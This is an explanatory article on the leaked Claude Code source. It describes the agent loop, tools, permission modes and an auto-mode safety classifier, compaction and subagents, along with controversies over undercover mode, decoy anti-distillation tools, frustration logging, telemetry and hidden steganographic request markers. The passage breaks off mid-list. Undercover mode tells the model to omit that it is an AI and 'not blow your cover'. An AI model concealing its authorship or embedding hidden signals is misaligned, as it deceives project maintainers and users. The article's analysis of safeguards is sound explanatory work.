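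*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, reports that the system prompt consists of a dozen or more named sections. The sections that never change come first, which lets Anthropic's servers store their work on that part and reuse it for the next call (prompt caching). One instruction tells Claude not to "propose changes to code you haven't read". Another tells it not to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures, though Anthropic introduced that instruction for its own staff first.

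For the example task, the loop might run five times. The details here are invented, but the order of events follows the code:

1. The model replies with a tool call to run `npm test`. The harness checks permission, runs the tests and adds the output to the conversation. One test fails because the program accepts an expired login.
2. The model asks to read `auth.test.ts` and `auth.ts`. The harness adds both files to the conversation.
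3. The model asks for an edit to `auth.ts`. The harness checks permission again and changes the file.
4. The model asks for another run of `npm test`, and this time every test passes.
5. The model replies with a short explanation and no tool call, so the loop stops.

Liu and colleagues call all of this one turn. A turn can also end because the user interrupts it, it reaches a maximum length, or the context no longer fits. The harness tries to recover from some failures before ending the turn. If a reply breaks off at the length limit, the harness can try up to three times to get the rest, and if the main model is unavailable, it can switch to another.

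Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Some other agents follow a fixed flow chart, and others explore several courses of action and pick the best. Claude Code commits to one course and never backtracks by itself. If the edit in step 3 had been wrong, the model would have had to detect the error from the test output in step 4 and request another edit. Liu and colleagues describe this design as trading a thorough search for simplicity and speed.

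### Tools, and which of them can run together

When a reply contains several tool calls, the harness runs some at the same time and others one by one, depending on whether the tool can change anything. Barbaste and colleagues found that a tool runs alone unless its developer has marked it as safe to combine. Reading and searching files are safe, while edits and shell commands (text commands to the operating system, such as `npm test`) are not. The harness runs neighbouring safe calls together, at most ten at a time.

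Suppose the model asks for these five things in one reply:

1. read `auth.ts`
2. read `auth.test.ts`
3. search the project for the word `expiry`
4. edit `auth.ts`
5. read `auth.ts` again

The harness can run the first three together, because none of them affects the others. It then makes the edit, and does the last read after that. If it did the edit and the last read together, the model might get the old text or the new text, depending on which finished first. Two simultaneous edits to one file could be worse, because both would start from the same old version and the one that saved last would erase the other's change.

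To save more time, the harness can start running the first tool calls while the rest of the reply is still arriving. If a call finishes early, the harness holds its result so that it can return all the results in the order the model made the calls, which is the order the model expects.

Claude Code has up to 54 built-in tools, by Liu and colleagues' count. Nineteen are always present, including those for editing files, running shell commands, searching the web and starting a subagent. The other 35 depend on feature flags, the user's system and whether the user works at Anthropic, so an ordinary user would have fewer than 54. A simple mode cuts the list to three tools, for running commands, reading files and editing files.

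Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in the leaked code. Neither study explains its count in enough detail to reconcile the two. Liu and colleagues also mention about 42 folders of tool code, so the figure of 43 may be close to a count of folders, some of which could hold more than one tool.

Users can add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs such as a database. Every tool needs a description of how to use it, and these descriptions take up space in the context. The harness can therefore send only the names of some tools and let the model look up their descriptions. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that this shortens the prompt by about 40 percent, but the figure is rough because they read the code and did not measure the program while it ran.

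Users can extend Claude Code in three other ways. A skill is a set of written instructions that the model can load when a task calls for it. A hook is a user's script that the harness runs at a certain moment, such as just before a tool call, and the code defines 27 such moments. A plugin bundles skills, hooks and tools for others to install. Liu and colleagues think Anthropic kept these mechanisms separate because they use such different amounts of context. A hook uses none by default, while an MCP connection can use a lot.

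### The permission system

An agent that can run shell commands can delete files or send them to strangers. Claude Code therefore runs every tool call through a permission system, starting with rules that users or their employers can write.

A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the harness check with the user, and an allow rule lets the call through. Deny rules outrank ask rules, and ask rules outrank allow rules, even when the lower-ranked rule is more specific. If a company denies all shell commands and a programmer allows `npm test`, the tests will not run. When a rule denies a whole tool, the harness leaves that tool out of the list it sends to the model, so that the model doesn't make calls that would be blocked.

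If no rule settles the matter, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Liu and colleagues found seven:

| Mode | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| `plan` | Waits for the user to approve a plan before any of it is carried out |
| `default` | Asks the user about most operations |
| `acceptEdits` | Allows edits and simple file commands in the project folder, and asks about other shell commands |
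| `auto` | Lets a classifier judge calls that don't pass a few quick checks |
| `dontAsk` | Asks nothing, but still applies deny rules |
| `bypassPermissions` | Skips most questions, but keeps the checks that matter most for safety |
| `bubble` | Passes a subagent's request up to the user's terminal (internal use only) |

In `default` mode, the user might have to approve three steps of the example task, the two test runs and the edit. To avoid repeated requests, the user can turn an approval into a lasting rule. In `acceptEdits` mode, the edit would go through without approval, but the user would still have to approve the test runs.

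The classifier in `auto` mode is a second call to a language model. It gets the conversation, the proposed action and a written policy, and it allows the action, denies it or refers it to the user. Anthropic's employees have their own version of the policy. A quick first check handles the easy cases, and the others get a longer check in which the model reasons step by step. If the classifier denies the action, the harness passes the reason to the main model, which can then try something safer. The classifier's file is called `yoloClassifier.ts`, presumably after the slang for "you only live once".

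Permission only determines whether a command may run. Users can also turn on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a running command can reach. This helps even with an ordinary command like `npm test`, which runs test code that the user may not have read. The sandbox still restricts that code after the user approves the command.

The case for these automatic checks rests partly on Anthropic's finding, cited by Liu and colleagues, that users approve about 93 percent of permission prompts. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of approval fatigue, meaning that people click yes out of habit. The high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests in everyday programming are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how often people approve requests they should have refused.

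Other figures from Anthropic fit the idea better. The rate of automatic approval was about 20 percent among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40 percent by 750 sessions. The increase may reflect habit, or trust that Claude had earned. Anthropic also estimated that the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84 percent, which would give people more reason to read each one.

Liu and colleagues count seven layers of protection, and Barbaste and colleagues count three: hooks, the classifier and the question to the user. The list of seven also includes the sandbox and hiding denied tools from the model. The layers help most if they fail independently. Liu and colleagues warn that several of them take time or money to run, so pressure to make the program faster or cheaper could weaken more than one at once.

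### Five ways to shorten a conversation

A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. The window's size is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A long session with many files and test results will eventually outgrow any window, so the harness has to shorten the conversation, a process called compaction. Many agents drop the oldest messages or write one summary. Claude Code has five methods, and before each call to the model it goes through them from the mildest to the most drastic.

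Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the context has grown to 240,000, because several long tool results have just come in. Barbaste and colleagues found that the last method starts when the context comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit. If the whole window is usable, that point is 187,000 tokens. In practice it would be lower if the harness reserves room for the model's reply. The savings in this table are invented:

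| Step | What happens | Tokens saved | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 240,000 |
| Budget reduction | A reference replaces one very long test log | 28,000 | 212,000 |
| Snip | The oldest part of the conversation goes | 8,000 | 204,000 |
| Microcompact | Older tool results shrink | 9,000 | 195,000 |
| Context collapse | A summary stands in for an earlier stretch | 6,000 | 189,000 |
| Auto-compact | A model summarises the conversation | 149,000 | 40,000 |

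**Budget reduction** sets a maximum size for each tool result. If a result is too long, the model gets a reference to it instead of the full text. A few tools are exempt.

**Snip** removes old messages. The harness normally gets the context's size from a number attached to the model's last reply, and that number still includes whatever snip has just removed. In the example, the harness would overcount the context by 8,000 tokens and might write an unnecessary summary. The code avoids this by separately passing auto-compact the number of tokens snip removed.

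**Microcompact** works on individual tool results, which it identifies by ID number without reading their contents. One part of it is based on time. Another, optional part takes the prompt cache into account, because changing text near the start of a prompt can force Anthropic's servers to reprocess everything after it.

**Context collapse** gives the model a summary in place of an earlier part of the conversation. The harness keeps the original and can go back to it.

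**Auto-compact** uses a model to summarise the conversation. It requires an extra model call and loses the most detail, so the harness uses it only if the other four have not freed enough space. In the example, the harness would not have needed it if the other four had freed another 3,000 tokens.

The 40,000 tokens at the end could consist of 20,000 for the system prompt, tools and standing instructions, 4,000 for the summary, and 16,000 for four files Claude had been working on. The harness reloads these files because a summary is a poor substitute for code the model is about to edit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, it reloads at most five files, starting with the most recently modified. If a file has more than 5,000 tokens, the harness restores only its path, and the model has to open the file again.

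The harness also reloads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` file, but not instructions that apply only to a certain subfolder. Any special rules for the login code would be lost, except for what the summary mentioned, until Claude next opened a file they applied to. The handbook therefore advises users to put any rule that must survive into the main file. It dates from August and may describe a later version, though Barbaste and colleagues found the same five-file limit in the leaked code.

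Some users may not have had all five methods, because snip, context collapse and the cache-aware part of microcompact were behind feature flags. Without snip and context collapse, the context in the example would have shrunk from 240,000 to 203,000 tokens and then gone straight to a full summary.

Liu and colleagues criticise the design as hard to follow from the outside. Auto-compact leaves a summary that the user can read, but context collapse shows the user nothing, and users cannot easily check what the model can no longer see. The developers' comments help readers of the source somewhat. One records a January 2026 experiment in which a certain setting missed the prompt cache 98 percent of the time.

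### Subagents, memory files and session records

Claude can also save space by handing part of a job to a subagent, which is another run of the same loop with its own context window. In the example, it might send one to find out how the login code is organised. The subagent could read 60,000 tokens of code and write a 1,000-token report, and only the report would enter the main conversation. But a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, so Claude has to explain the task in full.

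Claude Code has up to six built-in kinds of subagent. One, called Explore, is meant for reading and searching and can't use the editing tools, while others write plans or run checks. Users can define more in a text file that sets the subagent's instructions, tools and permissions. By default, subagents work on the same files as the main agent, but a subagent can get a separate working copy of the project through Git so its changes don't conflict with other edits.

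Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that agent teams in plan mode use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session. Barbaste and colleagues found that Anthropic reduces the computation subagents need by giving some of them an exact copy of the main agent's system prompt, which lets the servers reuse work they have already stored.

Claude Code uses ordinary text files to store anything that should last longer than one session. `CLAUDE.md` files exist at four levels: for everyone in an organisation, for one user, for one project, and for one user's private notes on a project. Claude can also write memory files itself. The harness has a model read the memory files' headings and pick up to five files that seem relevant. Many other systems search their memory by converting text into lists of numbers and comparing them. Claude Code's method may bring in more text than it needs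 because it loads whole files, but users can open the files and correct them.

The harness sends the contents of `CLAUDE.md` as a message from the user, outside the system prompt. The model will usually follow these instructions, but nothing forces it to, so it could still run `npm publish` when `CLAUDE.md` says "never run `npm publish`". If the programmer adds a deny rule for that command, ordinary code blocks it whatever the model decides. The difference is easy to miss because both are lines in a settings folder.

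Claude Code records each session in a file on the user's computer. It almost always adds to this file without changing earlier entries, so the full conversation remains there even after compaction. Each subagent has a separate file, and a third kind of file lists the user's past prompts. When a user resumes an old session, the harness rebuilds the conversation from the record but does not restore permissions granted only for that session. Granting them again is inconvenient, but the project may have changed in the meantime. The harness also keeps snapshots of edited files so that users can undo Claude's changes.

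### The 1.6 percent estimate

Liu and colleagues write that an estimated 1.6 percent of the code is "decision logic" and the other 98.4 percent is the harness that supports it. Although the figures are precise, they are a community estimate, and Liu and colleagues don't give its source or method, so readers can't tell what was counted.

If the estimate refers to lines, 1.6 percent of 512,000 is about 8,200. The main loop, `query.ts`, is the obvious candidate for those lines, but it is only 68 kilobytes, which would average about eight characters per line, far too short for real code. Adding `QueryEngine.ts`, a related 47-kilobyte file, raises the average to only 14. So either the count included much more than the loop, or it was not a count of lines. If it was a count of files, 1.6 percent would be about 30 of the 1,884.

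The larger difficulty is deciding what to include. Claude's decisions come from the model's weights, which the package doesn't contain, so on a strict definition the share is zero. A broad definition would include the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the classifier's policy and the compaction code, since all of these affect what the model decides. The share could then easily be much more than 1.6 percent. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the code an AI wrote.

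The general point behind it is sound, and better evidence supports it. Barbaste and colleagues examined Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program whose agent is roughly 100 lines of code. Its makers report that it solves over 74 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software bugs. The figure reported for Claude Code in spring 2026 was 72.7 percent. The two tests used different models and conditions, so the results don't show that the smaller program is better. But they do suggest that an agent needs very little code to fix bugs, and that most of a commercial harness is there for other reasons, such as safety, convenience and cost.

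### Claude Code and Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is one of Claude Code's main competitors. Its source code was already public, so the leak let people compare the code of the two programs.

Barbaste and colleagues compared Claude Code with Codex in a study dated July 2026. They used a July release of Codex but the March source for Claude Code, because they had nothing newer, although Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206 by then. The comparison therefore gives Codex about four more months of development. That is enough time for large changes, since Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between the study's April and July snapshots. Anthropic may since have added features that the study found only in Codex.

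| | Claude Code (March 2026) | Codex (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | TypeScript | Rust |
| Built-in tools | 43 | 25 to 30 |
| Tools running together | Only those marked safe, up to ten at once | Only those marked safe |
| Permission checks | Hooks, classifier, question to the user | Written rules, hooks, a model that reviews requests, sandbox |
| Sandbox | Optional | Part of the normal design |
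| System prompt | Assembled from sections in the program | One per model, updated from OpenAI's servers |
| Compaction | Summary near the limit of the window | Summary at an adjustable limit, made locally or on OpenAI's servers |
| Long-term memory | Text files | A background agent collects and edits memories |

Claude Code and Codex are more alike than their different programming languages suggest. Both have a loop around a model, run tools one at a time unless they are marked as safe, and summarise the conversation when it gets too long. Barbaste and colleagues think the main remaining difference is how the programs keep users safe. Codex relies more on the operating system to confine what a command can do. Claude Code relies more on reviewing each action beforehand, with confinement as an extra. A review can take account of what the user wanted, which an operating system can't do, but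 confinement still works when the reviewer makes a mistake.

Codex has also copied from Claude Code. Its hooks have almost exactly the same names, and it can import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. The copying was noticed between April and July, after the leak, but OpenAI could have done all of it without seeing the leaked code. Users have to write the hook names in their own settings, and the session files are on their computers.

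### What the source cannot show

The leak didn't include the model or the software on Anthropic's servers, so the source shows only what the harness sends out and what it does with the answer. For example, a reader can see the policy that the classifier receives, but not how often the classifier is wrong.

It is also hard to know which features were in use. Comparing the source with the minified bundle from the same package can show which features Anthropic's build left out. But some features are controlled through GrowthBook, a service that lets a company switch them on and off remotely while the program is running. These settings could differ between users and change from day to day. Liu and colleagues describe KAIROS, an assistant that would keep working in the background, but could not confirm that any user had it.

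It is also difficult to tell from the code what Anthropic's engineers intended. Comments sometimes explain a programmer's reasons, but Liu and colleagues base most of their account of Anthropic's aims on what the company has published. Their thirteen "design principles" are a sensible way to organise the code, but it is not known whether Anthropic's engineers thought in those terms.

Reading the code also cannot establish how well Claude Code works. Liu and colleagues predict that agents like it will write more duplicate code than a programmer who knows the whole project, because the model never sees the whole project at once. They cite a study of 807 projects that had adopted Cursor, another AI coding tool, in which the complexity of the code rose by 40.7 percent. That is consistent with their prediction, but testing it for Claude Code would require running the program on real projects and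 examining the code it writes.

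## Undercover mode, decoy tools and the logging of user frustration

Much of the public argument about the leaked code concerned a few small features that Anthropic had not announced. Alex Kim, who publishes as alex000kim and had made one of the copies, started much of that argument on the day of the leak. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026) pointed to fake tools, a search for frustrated language in users' messages and an "undercover mode".

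### Undercover mode

Undercover mode removes two labels that Claude Code normally adds to its work. The first is a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6" in the commit message, the short note that describes a saved change. The second is the footer "Generated with Claude Code" on a pull request, which is a proposed change to someone else's project.

*Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, a programmer's blog post, gives the most detailed account of how undercover mode works. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code on public projects, where a careless message could reveal the name of an unreleased model. The program therefore compares the project's address with a built-in list of twenty to thirty private Anthropic repositories. Undercover mode is on unless the address is on the list, even if the project has no address or the check has not finished.

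The mode also removes the model's name from the system prompt so that Claude can't copy it into a message. It adds instructions, ending with "Do not blow your cover," to leave out codenames such as Capybara, unreleased version numbers, and the names of internal repositories and Slack channels. The approved examples include "Fix race condition in file watcher initialization", while "Fix bug found while testing with Claude Capybara" is forbidden.

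Only Anthropic's staff ever had undercover mode, because the public build leaves it out. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* wrongly reports that Claude Code tries to hide AI authorship whenever users publish code it wrote. As akitaonrails pointed out, the leak exposed a system that Anthropic had built to keep internal information out of commits.

Employees can force the mode on but not off. The blog post defends this choice on the grounds that having the mode on by mistake leaves a credit out of a commit, while having it off by mistake could put a codename in a public project's permanent history.

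"Hiding internal codenames is reasonable," Kim wrote, in a passage quoted by Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." On Hacker News, people who shared this objection quoted the instruction to leave out "any mention that you are an AI". One compared the mode to junk mail made to look like an official letter. Another argued that where code comes from affects how carefully a reviewer needs to check it, even when two versions are identical line for line. The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* suggested that Anthropic might have been responding to open-source projects that refuse AI-written contributions.

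Other commenters thought people were overreacting. They said the file was mostly about internal names, which ordinary users don't have to worry about, and that any user could already turn off the credit lines with a documented setting. One instruction that sounded sinister, to write commit messages "as a human developer would", continues with only a request to describe the change, which most projects want anyway.

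The existing setting answers part of the complaint, since other users can also leave out the credit to Claude. But they can choose whether to do so, while an Anthropic employee working on a public project could not. The need to protect codenames doesn't fully explain the design either. Anthropic could have kept a credit line without revealing any codename, because "Claude Code" is the name of a public product and, according to the blog post, the normal credit line already substitutes a public model name when the current one isn't recognised.

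Kim's phrase is still a little too strong. The quoted instructions require Claude to omit its role and write in a developer's style, but none requires it to claim to be a person. The omission matters most in projects that ban AI-written code or require contributors to declare it. The source code does not show whether Anthropic's staff used the mode in such projects, but the mode's existence suggests that they regularly used Claude for public code. This point came up again in the debate over copyright.

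### Decoy tools

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A company that wanted to copy Claude's abilities as a coding agent could record many requests and replies and train its own model on them. Since requests include the tool descriptions, the recordings would also show how Claude chooses between tools.

Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* describes a setting in the code, `anti_distillation: ['fake_tools']`, that adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to requests in order to spoil recordings of them as training data. For instance, if a request listed real tools for reading files and running tests alongside an invented one for repairing archives, a model trained on it might learn to rely on a tool that doesn't exist. Users don't see or interact with the decoys.

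One commenter on Hacker News wondered who paid for the decoy tools, since Anthropic charges many customers by the token and tool descriptions use tokens. The commenter reasoned that either the bill would not match a recorded session or users would be paying for fake tools. The leaked code doesn't show which is true because Anthropic's servers do the billing. It also doesn't show which users received decoys, because a feature flag seems to have controlled them.

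The threat was real. In mid-June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026). That is the company's own claim, but there is some independent evidence of distillation. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) describes February research by Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models it tested. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes identified itself as Claude.

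Distillation isn't illegal, and leading American companies do it too. But querying Claude millions of times to build a competing model violates Anthropic's terms. None of this evidence shows whether the decoy tools made any difference.

### Client attestation and the OpenCode dispute

The code also contained client attestation, a check meant to help Anthropic's servers tell whether a request comes from a genuine copy of Claude Code. Anthropic had a commercial reason for the check, and it had been in a dispute over the same issue with OpenCode, a coding agent that works with models from several companies.

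Programmers can pay Anthropic for each token they use through an API key, or buy a Claude subscription for a flat monthly fee, up to $200 for the Max plan. OpenCode let its users log in with a Claude subscription, so they could use Claude's most expensive model, Opus, at the flat rate in a program that Anthropic didn't control. For example, someone whose work would have cost $1,000 at token prices might have paid $200.

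In early 2026 Anthropic began to block this. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, said the reason was that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and unusual usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users often blamed the model when something went wrong. Programmers on Hacker News preferred a simpler explanation. They compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Claude Code limits how fast customers can eat and OpenCode removes the limit.

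The two explanations are compatible. A company can't easily fix errors in a program it didn't write, and it also loses money if a flat fee attracts customers who run agents all day. Cost better explains why Anthropic still allowed other harnesses to connect with an API key, since these could cause the same bugs but their users paid for every token.

*Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Anthropic next published new consumer terms, between 17 and 20 February, that restricted subscription logins to Claude Code and the claude.ai website. Around the same time, however, OpenAI let people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode and two other tools. On 19 March Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode, which complied.

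Bob (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode* that OpenCode removed its plugin for Claude logins, a system prompt file for Claude and the Anthropic entry in its list of providers. Bob was promoting a rival agent, gptme, but OpenCode made these changes in public. The news was the top story on Hacker News the next day.

The leak came less than two weeks later, and Kim wrote that the dispute made some of the findings "more pointed". Anthropic had just used lawyers to keep other programs away from its subscriptions, and the leaked code contained a technical measure that could serve the same purpose. In its published conditions, Anthropic also requires companies that run Claude Code inside their own products to leave the program unmodified and keep all of its login methods.

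### The frustration check

Scientific American reports that Claude Code searches what users type for signs of annoyance, such as profanity, insults and phrases like "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Unlike undercover mode, the check is not limited to Anthropic's staff.

The method is a regular expression, a decades-old way of searching text for fixed patterns without understanding what the user means. A pattern for "this sucks" could also match a bug report such as "this sucks up too much memory", and would miss sarcasm such as "Wonderful, you've deleted my tests again". Kim called it "peak irony" for a language-model company to detect feelings this way, but also saw that a pattern search costs almost nothing, while having a model read every message for its mood would be expensive with so many users.

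Kim was not alarmed by the feature, telling Scientific American that it doesn't change how Claude responds and is "just a product health metric" that lets Anthropic see whether users are getting more frustrated from one release to the next. A crude search is enough for that. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of messages in every version, a rise in flagged messages from 5 to 8 percent after an update would still be a useful warning.

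Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, worried more about what could happen to the records later. Bogen said that even with a simple signal, "how you use that information is a separate governance question". Older internet platforms also began by collecting small behavioural cues, and later used them to help decide what people saw and how to classify them. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

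Bogen's concern doesn't conflict with Kim's reading. Kim described what the code did in March, and nobody has shown that Anthropic used the records for anything else. But users can't tell from the code they run what a company does with the data afterwards, so they have to rely on its published policies.

### Wider telemetry claims

Some reports described much broader data collection. According to CPO Magazine, Claude Code's telemetry (the data it sends back to Anthropic about how it is running) can include the user's email address, account and organisation IDs, terminal type and active feature flags. The magazine also says that the program "saves and uploads a copy of every file that it looks at" and that Anthropic can keep these files for up to five years.

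Anthropic had disclosed before the leak that Claude Code collected telemetry. A 2025 version of its *Data policies* stated that the program logged "operational metrics such as latency, reliability, and usage patterns" through an outside service, Statsig. By May 2026 the wording had changed to say that Claude Code sent these metrics to Anthropic. Anthropic says that the logs contain no code or file paths and that users can turn logging off with the `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` setting. Logging is off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex.

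This description is vague, though. The telemetry section doesn't mention email addresses or account IDs, and few readers would guess that "usage patterns" might include swearing. Anthropic already knows the email address of anyone who logs in, but including it in the logs links the measurements to a named person.

The claim about uploaded files is misleading. The harness has to send the text of any file Claude works on, so when a user asks for a fix to `auth.ts`, the file's contents go to Anthropic as part of the request, not as a secret second copy. Files that Claude never opens stay on the user's computer unless another tool result includes their text.

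How long Anthropic keeps the data depends on the account:

| Account or choice | How long Anthropic keeps the data |
|---|---|
| Consumer plan, training allowed | 5 years |
| Consumer plan, training not allowed | 30 days |
| Business plan or API key | 30 days as standard |
| Enterprise plan with "zero data retention" | Not kept on its servers |
| Conversation sent with the `/feedback` command | 5 years |

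The five-year figure is therefore correct for some users, and Anthropic had published it itself. Consumers who had agreed to training months earlier could easily have forgotten that this also covered their private code.

Michael Bell, head of the security company Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that telemetry starts before the user types anything, and that certain settings could expand it to full prompts, file contents and whole conversations. He didn't show that Anthropic had switched on the expanded collection for ordinary customers.

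### The hidden markers

On 30 June 2026, three months after the leak, two people discovered that Claude Code was hiding information in its requests, which Anthropic had not documented. A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 found this while taking apart version 2.1.196 to restore a disabled feature. A web developer who publishes as Thereallo independently reached the same conclusion that day, according to *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic. Neither had a source map for this version, so they worked from the minified code.

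The information was in a sentence that tells the model the date. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the relevant functions. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) These two lines look almost the same:

```
Today's date is 2026-06-30.
Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.
```

The second has slashes in the date and a different character for the apostrophe. Claude Code used slashes if the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China. The apostrophe depended on the server to which the user had directed the program:

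| Server address | Apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | The usual straight one |
| On a list of known domains | Right single quotation mark |
| Contains the name of a Chinese AI lab or service | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Both | Modifier letter prime |

A computer would have produced the second line above if it was set to Shanghai time and sent its requests to an address ending in `moonshot.ai`, which belongs to a Chinese AI lab. Four apostrophes and two date formats gave eight combinations, just enough to record the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the time zone was Chinese, whether the domain was on the list, and whether the address contained a lab's name.

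The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) that the list had 147 entries, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and many services that resell access to Claude. It also contained the bare ending `cn`, so every address in China's national domain matched. Anthropic had stored the list in scrambled form and never mentioned the feature in its release notes.

The program made these checks only if the user had replaced Anthropic's server address. People do this to use a company gateway, a service that switches between models, or a reseller. A programmer in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic (through a VPN, for example) would have sent the ordinary sentence, so reports that Claude Code tracked the location of Chinese users in general were too broad. Someone in Paris who used a gateway on the list, however, would have received a marker.

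IT之家 dates the feature to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, two days after the leak. That would explain why the many people who read the code of version 2.1.88 had not reported it.

Thereallo thought it made sense for Anthropic to look for resellers and distillation, and wrote that this was "not a malicious feature", but objected to the secrecy. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field and announced it in the release notes. Thereallo argued that, in a tool that depends on its users' trust, the hidden signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". This matters for the telemetry dispute because the main evidence in Anthropic's favour there is its own documentation.

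Shihipar replied on X within a day that the markers were an "experiment" the team had launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar added that Anthropic had since introduced stronger measures and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". Belanger, citing The Washington Post, reports that resellers offered subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12.

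Shihipar explained what the markers were for but not why Anthropic had hidden them. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, an article for the Chinese developer site CSDN, noted that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had told nobody. Penligent added in July that the company had not published a technical account of how its servers processed the markers or how long it kept the results.

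Anthropic removed the code in a release in early July. On 3 July Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distillation a few weeks earlier, told its employees to stop using Claude Code for work because of "back-door risks". On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 posed a serious threat. It advised users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code, which suggests it believed Anthropic had really removed it.

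The platform called the feature a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The point about consent is fair, but the published functions don't give an outsider a hidden way into a computer, as a backdoor normally does. They added three answers to a message the user was already sending. The markers contained no name or account number, although Thereallo's code shows that the user's email address could appear in the same part of the request.

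Anthropic replied that people in China were never authorised to use Claude Code, as Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. The company blocks customers there, and those who got around the block were breaking its terms. This leaves the complaint about disclosure unanswered, especially for users outside China whose gateway was on the list.

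## Unreleased features in the code and what became of them

The leaked source contained features that customers could not use, and many readers took them for Anthropic's product plans. The best known were KAIROS, an assistant that keeps working in the background, and Buddy, a virtual pet. By December 2026 Anthropic had released something similar to each of the five main ones. It kept the names of only two, Ultraplan and Buddy, and later withdrew both.

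### Why the source map included them

Anthropic builds separate versions of Claude Code for its staff and its customers from the same source code. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, an analysis of the leaked code, explains that the two differ in a constant called `USER_TYPE`, which is set to `ant` in the staff version. When the bundler makes the customer version, it deletes the code that depends on a check for `ant`, because that check would always fail. The check appears 357 times in 165 files, about 9 percent of the files that leaked.

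Compile-time flags for individual features work the same way. Take this invented line:

```
if (feature('BUDDY')) showPet();
```

If the Buddy flag is off, the bundler replaces `feature('BUDDY')` with `false` and removes the whole line, but the source map still contains it.

After each build, Anthropic also ran an automatic check that searched the customer version for a list of internal codenames and stopped the build if it found any. The check evidently did not cover the source map, since the codenames leaked with it.

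The map did not preserve everything, though. If only deleted code uses a file, the bundler may leave that file out of the bundle, and therefore out of the map. This would explain why *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* counts 108 modules behind flags but reports that little more than references to them leaked.

Other features had remote switches, so their code was already on customers' computers in minified form, and the leak only made it easier to read.

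Axios, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, reported that the code had dozens of flags for features that "appear fully built" but had not shipped. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* counts 44 flags but lists only 20 as unshipped, so a flag did not necessarily mean that a feature was unreleased.

### The five main features

**KAIROS**, from a Greek word for the right moment, would have let Claude Code act without waiting for the user to type. *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* (Kuberwastaken, 2026) describes a mode that regularly sends the model a short "tick" message, after which the model can act or stay quiet. KAIROS records its observations and actions in a daily log, which it can add to but not rewrite. It postpones any action that would hold up the user for more than 15 seconds. It also has its own tools for sending the user a file, sending a notification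 to the user's device, and following a pull request.

If an automatic test fails while a programmer is at lunch after opening a pull request, KAIROS could find the cause at the next tick, log it and notify the programmer, who would otherwise discover the failure an hour later.

It is unclear how much of KAIROS existed. VentureBeat reports that the name appears more than 150 times in the source, and Kuberwastaken presents KAIROS as an entire mode. But *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* had to infer the design from references and scaffolding. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a programmer's list of findings with file and line numbers, points only to a status variable and a flag check. It is safest to say that part of KAIROS leaked and that Anthropic may have had the rest.

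**autoDream** was much more complete. coder-rocks' *Dream* found about 500 lines of production code for it. autoDream starts a subagent to tidy Claude's memory files, which tend to fill up with outdated and contradictory notes. It runs only if at least 24 hours have passed since the last run, the user has had at least five sessions in that time, and no other run is in progress.

The subagent then works through four steps:

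1. It reads the existing memory files.
2. It looks for new information in logs and past sessions.
3. It updates the files, replacing words like "yesterday" with a date and deleting facts that have turned out to be wrong.
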